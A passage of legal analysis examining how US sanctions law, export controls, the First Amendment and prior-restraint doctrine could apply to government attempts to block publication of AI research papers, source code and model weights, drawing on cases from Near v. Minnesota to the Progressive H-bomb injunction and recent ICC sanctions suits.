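The Biden administration withdrew the restrictions before any appeals court ruled. Congress later passed a separate statute against TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025.

If officials used IEEPA to make a website stop hosting a published model, they probably could not defend the order as merely regulating hosting, because of the reasoning in *Marland*. A better argument would be that weights are not informational materials at all. Every example in the statute is something people read, watch, look at or listen to, except perhaps a CD-ROM, which can hold software. But the statute's words "any information" are much broader than its examples. No court has ruled on Legion LegalTech's claim that a model's output falls within the exception, or on the harder question of whether weights do.

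### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

Sanctions usually forbid services as well as goods and money, and helping a colleague write a paper can be a service. The best recent guide to how courts treat such speech is the lawsuits over Executive Order 14203, which President Trump signed in February 2025. He used IEEPA to sanction people connected with the International Criminal Court (ICC), a tribunal in The Hague that had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The order bars Americans from providing "funds, goods, or services" to anyone sanctioned under it.

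Two American law scholars who had advised the ICC's prosecutor sued in New York. In *Rona v. Trump*, Furman (2025) permanently blocked the government from punishing them. According to the SDNY Blog's *Judge Furman Permanently Enjoins Executive Order Penalizing Providing Services to Sanctioned Persons*, he reasoned that the order let the scholars speak freely only if their speech did not have the "function or purpose" of benefiting the prosecutor. The order therefore restricted speech based on its content and was subject to strict scrutiny, which it failed.

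In July 2025, a judge in Maine ruled similarly for two human rights advocates. Just Security's *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*, written by one of the plaintiffs in *Rona*, reports that the judge thought the order would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny. The Maine court refused to dismiss the case on September 28, 2026, according to the ACLU's *Court Denies Trump Administration's Bid to Dismiss Case Challenging ICC Sanctions* (2026). In a third suit, by an American prosecutor at the ICC, the government licensed his work instead of defending the order.

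The government's main defense in Maine was that the advocates had no reason to fear the sanctions. Underwood (2025), in *Defendants' Reply in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, a Justice Department brief, cited the informational materials exception and OFAC guidance that protected speech does not violate sanctions. But a footnote distinguishes "pure independent speech", which is allowed, from "services that primarily provide a benefit to a sanctioned person". Under that distinction, an article about a sanctioned laboratory's work would be allowed, but detailed comments on the laboratory's draft might count as a service.

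The broadest ruling came on November 23, 2026, in a suit by two advocacy groups. Judge Furman permanently barred the administration from penalizing people who submit evidence to the ICC (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC*). Earlier rulings had protected only the people who sued, while this one protects all Americans (Hurowitz, 2026, *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine*). The ruling also covers sharing information with three sanctioned Palestinian groups and a United Nations official. The government may well challenge its breadth on appeal, because in 2025 the Supreme Court restricted orders that protect people outside a lawsuit.

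Foreigners abroad have had less success in court. Francesca Albanese, the UN official, is an Italian citizen living in Tunisia. Her husband and daughter sued over the sanctions against her and won at first, but in *Cali v. Trump* (2026) a D.C. Circuit panel let the government enforce most of the sanctions during the appeal. Two of the three judges wrote that the First Amendment does not protect what foreign citizens say outside the United States, even if they own a home in the country or once lived there. They added that foreigners inside the country may have constitutional rights.

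These decisions rest mainly on the First Amendment, not the exception, and they involved weak security claims. Furman found that the government had offered too little evidence to justify its restriction on legal advice. The government would have a stronger case if an American were helping a weapons laboratory train a model. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups expert advice, even about peaceful ways to settle disputes. But Underwood points out that the statute in that case has no exception for informational materials.

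### The tariff decision and new uses of IEEPA

The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress for the most consequential powers, so broad or ambiguous wording is not enough. Courts applying it look at how much power an official is claiming and whether anyone has used the statute that way before. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in 2022 to stop a federal agency from shifting the country's electricity production away from coal, and in 2023 to stop the cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt.

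In 2025, President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country, relying on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of property. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that these words do not authorize tariffs. The majority reasoned that "regulate" does not ordinarily mean "tax," and that Congress says so expressly when it lets a president set tariffs.

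Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes and that no president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in its half century of existence. Justice Kagan and two others thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Lower courts must therefore follow the majority's reading of IEEPA's verbs, but the passage about emergency statutes is not binding.

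The decision is of limited help to an AI company because IEEPA's list of powers omits tariffs but includes the power to "prohibit" an "exportation." A ban on sending unpublished weights to China would also have a precedent, since presidents used IEEPA to keep the EAR in force from 2001 to 2018, when the main export control statute had lapsed.

An order requiring every American laboratory to get approval before publishing would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. No president appears to have used IEEPA to stop Americans from publishing their own research, and the EAR excluded published information throughout those 17 years. The majority also described IEEPA's powers as ways of sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans "engaged in foreign commerce", a phrase that fits a company selling access abroad better than one publishing a paper for free in the United States.

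### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 does not require a foreign interest, so officials might turn to it when IEEPA does not apply. The Act lets the president make companies fill defense orders before other orders and allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. It also lets officials demand information about industry. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them.

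In October 2023, President Biden used the information power to order companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests and how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Act does not expressly let officials forbid publication. An official could try to make secrecy a condition of allocating a facility or service, but a court would probably require clearer wording in the Act. A priority order could still slow a release, for instance by reserving computing power that the company needed to finish its model. Officials would also learn from a report under the Act what the company was about to publish, which might give them time to use another law.

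### The running example and a sanctioned co-author

The president would have little chance of using IEEPA to stop the company's release. The company owns its work, the paper clearly falls within the exception, and the source code probably does too. It is less certain that the exception covers the weights, but they are finished and BIS no longer lists them. The two foreign authors make little difference, because the company presumably owns what its employees write.

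The answer could change if one author worked at a sanctioned institution abroad, depending on which list the institution was on. Some Chinese universities, such as Beihang University in Beijing, are on the Entity List, BIS's export blacklist. Being listed does not forbid writing a paper with their staff, and the exclusion for fundamental research would usually cover the drafts. Confidential code and unpublished weights would need more care unless the company had planned from the start to publish them.

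OFAC's list of blocked persons poses a much greater legal risk, because it can make almost any dealing with the institution a crime. The company could still read and cite the institution's published papers and receive a finished manuscript. Joint work is riskier, since the paper is not yet "fully created" and the American authors' contribution might count as a service to the institution. The general license for publishing with Iranian authors would not necessarily help if OFAC had blocked the institution under a different program, such as its weapons proliferation sanctions.

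The American authors could rely on *Rona*, but the co-author abroad probably could not. Many employers would not wait for a court to rule. Albanese's family alleged that Georgetown and Columbia cut their ties with her after the sanctions, according to a May 2026 ruling in her case reproduced in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (Smith and Radhakrishnan, 2026). *The ICC Sanctions and the Exchange of Ideas Across Borders*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a scholarly association that worried about even hosting her at an online event. The company should ask OFAC for a license or written guidance before the joint work begins, although the two advocacy groups that won in November had asked OFAC about their own plans and received no reply.

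## Whether papers, code and model weights count as speech

The First Amendment helps a researcher only if the government is restricting speech. Lawyers call this threshold question "coverage" and distinguish it from "protection," which is whether the First Amendment forbids the restriction. An advertisement for a medicine is speech, so the government must justify restricting it in court, and may succeed. Selling the medicine is not speech, so a ban on sales needs only a rational basis.

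Coverage is easiest to establish for papers, harder for source code, and hardest for model weights, which almost nobody reads.

### Research papers

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic AI research because of long-standing precedents on academic freedom. They think company research is probably protected too, though perhaps less strongly. That seems too cautious for an ordinary paper. Courts give less protection to commercial speech, which mainly means advertising, and a paper on a training method isn't advertising just because its authors work for a company that sells AI.

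A paper also remains speech if readers can use it to do something dangerous. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a reference book to pick wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book as a defective product. It called the book "pure thought and expression" and contrasted it with aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass. The chart cases, which arose from plane crashes, show that judges sometimes treat information as a tool when people rely on it without thinking about it. Those cases concerned compensation, so they don't show that the government could ban charts.

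### Encryption code in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition. Anyone who wanted to export it needed a license, and the department counted posting it online as exporting it. Three people sued over the right to share source code.

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that prints the source code of several ciphers. Officials said he could export the book freely but needed a license to export a diskette containing the same code, because a user could easily turn it into a working program. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge in Washington assumed that the code was speech without deciding the point, applied intermediate scrutiny and ruled for the government. An appeals court sent the case back the next year because the rules had changed, and the case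 ended without a decision on whether code is speech.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. In June 1992 he submitted the source code and explanatory papers to the State Department, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department told him he needed a license to publish. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, likening programming languages to German and French. Later that year she held the licensing rules unconstitutional. The government then moved most encryption software to the Commerce Department's export rules but kept the license requirement. Bernstein challenged the new rules and won again.

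A divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld Bernstein's victory in May 1999. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Daniel J. Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice et al*, wrote for the majority that the rules operated as a licensing scheme for publication. She relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and to let others test them. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was a tool for building things, even if academics sometimes shared it to show what they had built.

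In September 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999) ordered the panel's opinion withdrawn so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

The third plaintiff was Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* recounts that he taught encryption in a course on computer law and feared the export rules might stop him from admitting foreign students. He also wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that four of his programs needed a license, although he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without one.

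In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate. It also said that code's ability to run on a computer affects how far the government may regulate it. The court therefore chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back for the trial judge to apply that standard.

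### What the government changed

By then, Commerce had changed the rules. Starting in January 2000, it let people post publicly available encryption source code without a license, as long as they gave the government the code's web address. The Ninth Circuit's rehearing became moot. The Sixth Circuit left the amended rules for the trial judge to consider and did not decide whether either version was constitutional.

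No appeals court ruling striking down an export license for source code is therefore in force. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Bernstein's case, gives a more favorable account in its criticism of the June 2026 order against Anthropic. EFF writes that the 1990s litigation helped establish that "code is speech" and that courts recognized the government was overreaching. Judge Patel and the Ninth Circuit panel did say so. But her rulings do not bind other judges, the panel's opinion has been withdrawn, and the court in *Junger* did not decide whether the government had gone too far.

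The cases suggest that the government may give way when it expects to lose. A company can gain a lot from suing even if no court decides the constitutional question.

### Breaking the lock on DVDs

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows that counting as speech may give a program little protection once it does something harmful. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program called DeCSS on the magazine's website. It removed the encryption film studios used to stop people from copying DVDs. Eight studios sued him under a federal copyright law that forbids distributing such tools.

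The Second Circuit held that computer code that conveys information is speech, including object code, because some programmers can read it. But the court upheld an order forbidding Corley to post DeCSS. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the law was aimed at what the program did on a computer, and it compared the program to a skeleton key.

The court also built on *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), a case about software that generated instructions to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had promoted it as a system to follow automatically. The Second Circuit found that instructions meant to work "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient" were not speech. Under these two decisions, the same program can be speech when one programmer sends it to another for study, but not when a customer follows it automatically.

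### Files for 3D-printed guns

The current dispute over code began with Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes computer files for making guns on 3D printers. In 2013 the State Department warned the company that it might be breaking export rules. The company took the files down and later sued. In 2015 a federal judge in Texas treated the files as speech but found that the rules probably survived intermediate scrutiny. The Fifth Circuit declined to block the rules and did not rule on the speech claim. The parties settled before any court definitively resolved that claim, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, an article in the *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology*.

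New Jersey then passed its own law in November 2018, making it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, if the recipient is in the state and has no manufacturer's license. Defense Distributed challenged the law. A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2023 because the complaint did not explain what the files expressed. The judge invited the company to add detail, but it declined and appealed.

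In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, decided on February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit agreed with the trial judge. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code but that courts cannot assume it does, because code is "inherently functional". Anyone claiming coverage must show that the particular use of code that the law burdens communicates ideas. The court listed five matters to examine:

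- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

The court expressly rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music. Krause reasoned that a musical score has no purely functional use, whereas code can carry out a task without expressing anything. She borrowed two examples from the law professor Orin Kerr. Robbing a bank may be the best way to teach someone how to do it, and kicking a person in the shins conveys the idea of a kick very well, but there is no constitutional right to do either. If all code counted as speech, she suggested, laws against spreading ransomware would be open to challenge as restrictions on speech.

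Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its request for Supreme Court review, argues that the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early. Courts treat incitement and threats as speech despite their practical effects, and then ask when the government may punish them. The petition also points out that the same precision that lets programmers communicate through code often lets a computer run it. Under the Third Circuit's approach, someone with an unfamiliar technology might need almost expert evidence just to get past the first stage of a lawsuit.

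The company has a good point about lawsuits. A court that assumes the First Amendment applies can reject a weak claim by finding that the government had adequate reasons, which the government has to state. Under the Third Circuit's test, a judge may dismiss the case without hearing those reasons. The ransomware example doesn't prove that the test is necessary, since a ban on ransomware would almost certainly survive intermediate scrutiny.

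The petition overstates the disagreement between the courts. It says the Third Circuit denied coverage to computer code, but the court found only that the complaint lacked the facts needed to decide. *Corley* also excluded communication between a programmer and a computer from coverage. The petition cites *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit said that every appeals court to address the issue had treated code as speech. But the government had conceded that point, so the court did not need to decide it.

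According to Defense Distributed, a federal judge in Florida adopted the new test two weeks later in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* and refused temporary relief because the plaintiff had not supplied enough facts.

### Petition No. 26-184

On August 10, 2026, Defense Distributed petitioned the justices to decide when the First Amendment covers code and whether a court in New Jersey should have returned the case to Texas. The justices could take up only the second question, which would leave the speech ruling in place for now.

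New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The Court requested a response on September 24, and the state filed its brief opposing review on November 25. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), showed no decision on the petition as of December 2. The request suggests that at least one justice found the petition worth a closer look, but the Court rejects most petitions even after asking for a response. For now, *Junger* binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, while the Third Circuit's test binds those in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware.

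### The argument over weights

No court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights is speech. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Rozenshtein argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights function mainly as instructions for machines. Mark and Scher also expect courts to leave weights unprotected. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to treat as speech in *Bernstein*.

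The *Bernstein* panel expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence about whether people used it to communicate, so the case does not show that object code is unprotected. *Corley* later accepted object code as speech between programmers. A better argument against treating weights as speech is that they are even harder to read than object code. Researchers can sometimes identify what a group of weights does, but they cannot read a whole model that way.

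A developer could answer that researchers communicate through weights even if they don't read them. Suppose a laboratory reports that its training method makes a model less likely to deceive users. Other researchers can test that claim much more thoroughly with the weights, because they can examine the model's internal workings and retrain it to see whether the effect lasts. Fletcher gave similar reasons for treating encryption code as expressive.

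Model weights can help scientists check a paper's claims, but so can the laboratory mice and samples of new materials that scientists exchange, which are not speech. Under the Third Circuit's test, a developer would have a stronger claim if it showed that the weights themselves convey something, for instance by releasing them with a guide to particular internal features that the paper describes. The claim would be weaker for weights released mainly so that businesses can run a chatbot.

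Other arguments for coverage start from a model's output. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they model expressive activity and consist of it. This argument is weaker than it seems, because although developers train models on text, the resulting weights are not usually text that anyone could read, and a machine that produces speech is not necessarily speech itself.

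*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, bases its case for protection on the editorial choices developers make about training data, the aims of alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and guardrails. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. Justice Barrett agreed that an algorithm may simply carry out a human's expressive choice. But she asked whether a human has really made such a choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool decide what that means.

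Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* raises a similar doubt. If ChatGPT says that Paul was the best Beatle, everyone at OpenAI may disagree, so the answer is hard to describe as one person's message to another. The essay still accepts that weights and outputs may raise First Amendment issues. Barthold's argument seems strongest for choices that a developer made deliberately and can describe, such as training a model to argue for a political position, and weaker for unplanned abilities that emerged in training.

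Barthold also argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, so it may not matter that a model has no speech rights. The Supreme Court accepted something close to this in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the recipients, not those of the foreign governments sending the mail.

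This argument works better for a chatbot's answers than for its weights. Someone who downloads weights receives a file of numbers and has to run the model to get anything to read. Salib, a law professor, also argues that speech is protected only if it has a protected speaker. He would treat AI outputs like listening or loudspeakers, which help people communicate. These receive some First Amendment protection, but less than speech itself.

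Salib's approach could still help a developer. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, although neither is speech. A court might accept that weights are similarly a tool for writing and research. The government would reply that the Minnesota tax singled out the press, whereas a control on models that can help build weapons would apply to everyone.

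### When the item itself is not speech

Even if weights are not speech, the First Amendment can also apply because of the government's motive for restricting them. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), Vermont had stopped pharmacies from selling data about doctors' prescriptions to drug companies for marketing. The Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that the data were only a commodity, but it struck down the law because the state wanted to suppress marketing messages it disliked. An order restricting a model because it produced criticism of the president would face the same objection.

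Officials also may not use a restriction to punish a company for its public statements. According to EFF, a court issued a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic. EFF describes the sanctions as retaliation for the company's public refusal to allow certain military uses of its models. To win such a claim, a company must link the sanction to its statements, but it doesn't have to show that its model is speech.

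Judges can avoid deciding whether something counts as speech by assuming that the First Amendment covers it, as the judge in *Karn* did. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the law against TikTok called for First Amendment scrutiny, then upheld the law. A judge facing an urgent case about weights might well make the same assumption. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing law include First Amendment protections regardless.

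### The running example

The company's paper is almost certainly speech. The source code very probably is too, since the company is publishing it with the paper so that other programmers can study the method. In a court that follows the Third Circuit, the company should explain that purpose in detail in its complaint. It may be able to avoid such a court, because a company can usually sue federal officials in Washington, D.C., or where it is headquartered.

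If a court has to decide whether the weights are covered as speech, it could rule either way, though coverage seems somewhat less likely than not. The company could improve its chances with statements from researchers who need the weights to test the paper's claims. If it offered the model as a paid service instead, its customers would have a stronger argument than people who download the weights, because the customers would be asking to receive answers they can read.

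## When a US court may forbid publication in advance

Even if no agency can block a publication on its own, the Justice Department can ask a judge to forbid it. The Supreme Court has never upheld a national-security injunction against a publisher who had made no promise of secrecy, but in 1979 a trial judge issued one that kept a magazine article out of print for more than six months.

### *Near v. Minnesota*

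The modern rule against prior restraints comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. In 1927 a county attorney used it against *The Saturday Press* of Minneapolis, which had accused the police chief of graft and the county attorney himself of ignoring organized crime. A judge permanently barred the publisher from producing any such newspaper.

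The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that it is "of the essence of censorship" to make a publisher convince a judge that the articles are true and well meant. Officials who are falsely accused can sue for libel after publication.

Hughes added that the protection has limits. A government at war could stop a newspaper from printing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". He also listed obscenity and incitement to violence as exceptions. The Court did not need these remarks to decide the case, but later judges have treated the troopship as the standard example of what a government may suppress. Punishing the newspaper afterwards would not protect the ship, because an enemy could act on the sailing date as soon as it was published.

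### Justice Stewart's test

In June 1971 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* began publishing material from the Pentagon Papers. The government asked the courts to stop them, relying on the president's constitutional powers rather than a statute. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), four days after hearing the case. In a three-paragraph joint opinion, the majority agreed that the government had not met its "heavy burden" but did not explain what would meet it. All nine justices also wrote separate opinions.

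Justices Black and Douglas thought judges could never stop the press from publishing news. Justice Brennan would have required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a ship at sea. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice Marshall objected mainly that Congress had twice refused to give the president this power.

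Stewart's wording became the working test because five justices would have rejected any injunction that failed it. They were Stewart and White, along with Black, Douglas and Brennan, who held stricter views. In 1977 the Court told lower courts to follow the narrowest ground for a decision when no opinion has a majority, and lawyers usually treat Stewart's opinion as that ground.

The test for forbidding publication in advance is very hard to meet. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Stewart agreed with the government that some of the documents should stay secret, and Justice White was confident that publishing them would do substantial damage, yet both voted for the newspapers. But White limited his vote to cases in which Congress has not expressly authorized injunctions against publication. Congress has not passed such a law for AI research, but it could.

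### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wanted to show that official secrecy about the hydrogen bomb was futile. He wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, explaining how the bomb works. The magazine maintained that everything in the article was already public.

On February 27, 1979, the Energy Department received a copy of the article from the magazine's managing editor, who asked officials to check its accuracy. They concluded that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and its lawyer said it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. The government sued on March 8. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order the next day and, on March 26, a preliminary injunction meant to last until trial.

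Both sides submitted sworn statements from experts. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the first atomic bombs, stated for the government that the article described the essential design of thermonuclear weapons and that he did not believe the public literature revealed it. The secretaries of state and defense warned that publication would help such weapons spread. According to extracts in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, which the magazine printed that May, another expert thought everything in the article followed from well-known physics. The judge considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided that a panel would only add opinions.

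Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, conceded that the hydrogen bomb article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized country build one faster by steering it away from "blind alleys". He compared publishing it to publishing troop movements in wartime. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers as historical documents whose release threatened little more than embarrassment. The Atomic Energy Act also authorized injunctions.

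What Warren called the "disparity of risk" seems to have decided the matter. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom to publish, while a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Stewart's test. "Could possibly" is much weaker than "surely", and saving a country a few years of weapons research does not cause immediate damage. Warren used Stewart's words in his formal findings two days later, but the harm he described was still a faster weapons program. The disparity of risk argument would also justify suppressing almost anything connected with a terrible enough danger, however unlikely.

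The magazine soon had better evidence that the information was already public. Two government reports on bomb design had been on open shelves in the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years because of a declassification error. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts the government considered essential. Several publications had also printed guesses about the design. Warren still refused to lift the injunction on June 15. He held that the error had not put the reports in the public domain, and he found the published guesses too vague to matter.

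In *Morland v. Sprecher*, decided on July 2, 1979, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to order the appeals court to hear the case sooner. It reasoned that the defendants had effectively given up any right to a fast appeal by failing to ask the appeals court for one on free-speech grounds.

The case ended because a newspaper printed a letter about the bomb by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California. Hansen had written the 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy, and copies had reached several newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection*, whose circulation Time's *Printing atomic "secrets"* put at 11,398, printed it on September 16. The government dropped the case the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. It also dropped its case against the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley under a similar order. *The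 Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

### What the ruling is worth as precedent

The decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated October 1, consists of one word, "dismissed". No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning. Parker (2009), in the encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, describes Warren's opinion as continuing to provide precedent for decisions about classification. It is precedent only in the weak sense that lawyers can cite it, because no judge has to follow a preliminary ruling by a single trial court.

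The statute makes the case even less useful to a government trying to stop an AI paper. Warren added that he would have issued the injunction without a statute, but he did not need to decide that. The case is better evidence of how a trial judge may act when officials warn of a catastrophe and the judge has only days to decide.

### An efficiency method and a pathogen recipe

Mark and Scher expect courts to apply Stewart's test to any scheme for classifying AI research. They think the scheme's survival may depend on convincing a judge that misaligned AI is dangerous enough to meet that test. However, a judge would have to consider a particular text, and the efficiency paper in the running example is very different from a paper, written with an AI model's help, that gives complete step-by-step instructions for making a virus that could cause a pandemic.

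The efficiency paper leads to harm only if an AI laboratory adopts the method and trains a more capable model, and someone then misuses that model or loses control of it. Most readers would just use the method to save money. A single skilled reader could use the recipe to cause harm without anyone else's involvement, though the attempt might still fail, because laboratory work often goes wrong for reasons that written instructions leave out.

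The recipe might cause harm within months, while the efficiency method might take a year or more, which would give officials time to respond in other ways, such as tightening controls on chips. A judge who took "immediate" literally might refuse to block even the recipe, but that seems unlikely if the evidence is convincing. Brennan, who had one of the strictest views in 1971, was willing to assume that a government could suppress information in peacetime if it "would set in motion a nuclear holocaust", and a pandemic seems comparable.

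An injunction also prevents little if someone else is about to publish the same thing. Warren thought it significant that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first test. By contrast, if three other laboratories are working on similar training methods, the government would struggle to show that this paper makes much difference. The same objection could apply to the recipe if its steps are scattered across published articles. But Warren reasoned that finding and combining the relevant pieces takes skill, so a correct synthesis can reveal something new. That argument is weaker if anyone can get the same synthesis from an existing AI model.

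The government's best evidence may be secret. For example, it might know that a terrorist group has every step of the recipe but one. In the *Progressive* case, government lawyers told the court that some of their secret filings were more sensitive than Morland's article, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a 1979 press report. Secrecy also made it harder to test the government's claims. In April 1979 a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory sent Bethe documents that he believed bore "directly and importantly" on the case. His letter remained classified until 2001, and FAS (2002) later posted it. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told MPR (1979) that the order barred him from saying whether a newspaper's article about the bomb was accurate.

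An AI company in the same position would need lawyers and experts with security clearances, which the government grants. The outcome might then depend on how much the judge trusted officials' predictions.

A judge could also forbid publication of only part of a text. In 1979 the government asked to block only certain technical passages, and Warren thought people could debate nuclear policy without them. Similarly, a paper on the risks of engineered viruses could keep its argument without the instructions for making them, but the efficiency paper would have little content left without its method.

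### Licensing schemes and *Freedman*

When an agency requires permission before publication, courts look closely at the procedure. In the leading case, Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state convicted him, though it admitted that it would have approved the film.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Brennan (1965), in *Freedman v. Maryland*, set out what a film licensing scheme needs:

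- The censor must prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film.
- Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant the license or go to court.
- Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's law had none of this. The exhibitor had to sue, and in the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the process lasted six months. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance because its administrative stage alone could take 50 to 57 days.

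A rule requiring approval for papers on certain AI methods would depend on the papers' content, so it would probably need similar safeguards. Export licensing has few of them. BIS's regulations allow up to 90 days for an ordinary license decision, and a company that receives an is-informed letter has to go to court itself to challenge it. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* found the encryption rules defective because they lacked such safeguards, but the court later withdrew the panel's opinion.

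The government could argue that *Freedman* does not apply to model weights. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit rule for events in parks did not need *Freedman*'s procedures, as long as officials had clear standards and courts could review their decisions. A license for releasing any model above a certain amount of training computation might also count as content-neutral. Mark and Scher think a scheme for approving models would have enough procedural protection to satisfy the courts, but that would be true only if Congress or the agency included deadlines and court review.

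People who think a licensing law is unconstitutional can ignore it and challenge it if they are prosecuted, as Freedman did. They usually cannot do the same with an injunction. In *Walker v. Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions against Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights marchers who had disobeyed a court order, without deciding whether the order was constitutional. Two years later, it overturned a marcher's conviction under the permit law that the order had enforced. A company that receives an injunction is therefore safer obeying it and asking at once for a fast appeal.

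### Punishment after publication

The government may still prosecute a publisher after failing to get an injunction. Justice White warned the newspapers about this in 1971 and listed criminal laws that might apply. Two of them, both in the espionage chapter of the federal criminal code, carry up to ten years in prison. Section 798 forbids publishing classified information about codes and communications intelligence. Section 793(e) forbids anyone who has defense information without authorization from passing it to someone not entitled to receive it.

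Neither fits a company's own research well, since that research is neither classified nor a closely held government secret. Courts also haven't settled whether section 793(e) covers publication at all. Douglas pointed out that Congress used "publish" in nearby sections but not in that one. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose defense information, so no appeals court ruled on his First Amendment defense.

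A 1999 law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), forbids teaching people how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones, and carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant either intended the information to help someone commit a federal crime of violence or knew that a particular recipient planned to use it that way. Jarrett Smith, a soldier stationed in Kansas, pleaded guilty under this law in 2020 after giving bomb-making instructions online to an undercover FBI agent and others. A biologist who posted the virus recipe to warn the public about weak laboratory security would probably lack the required intent or knowledge.

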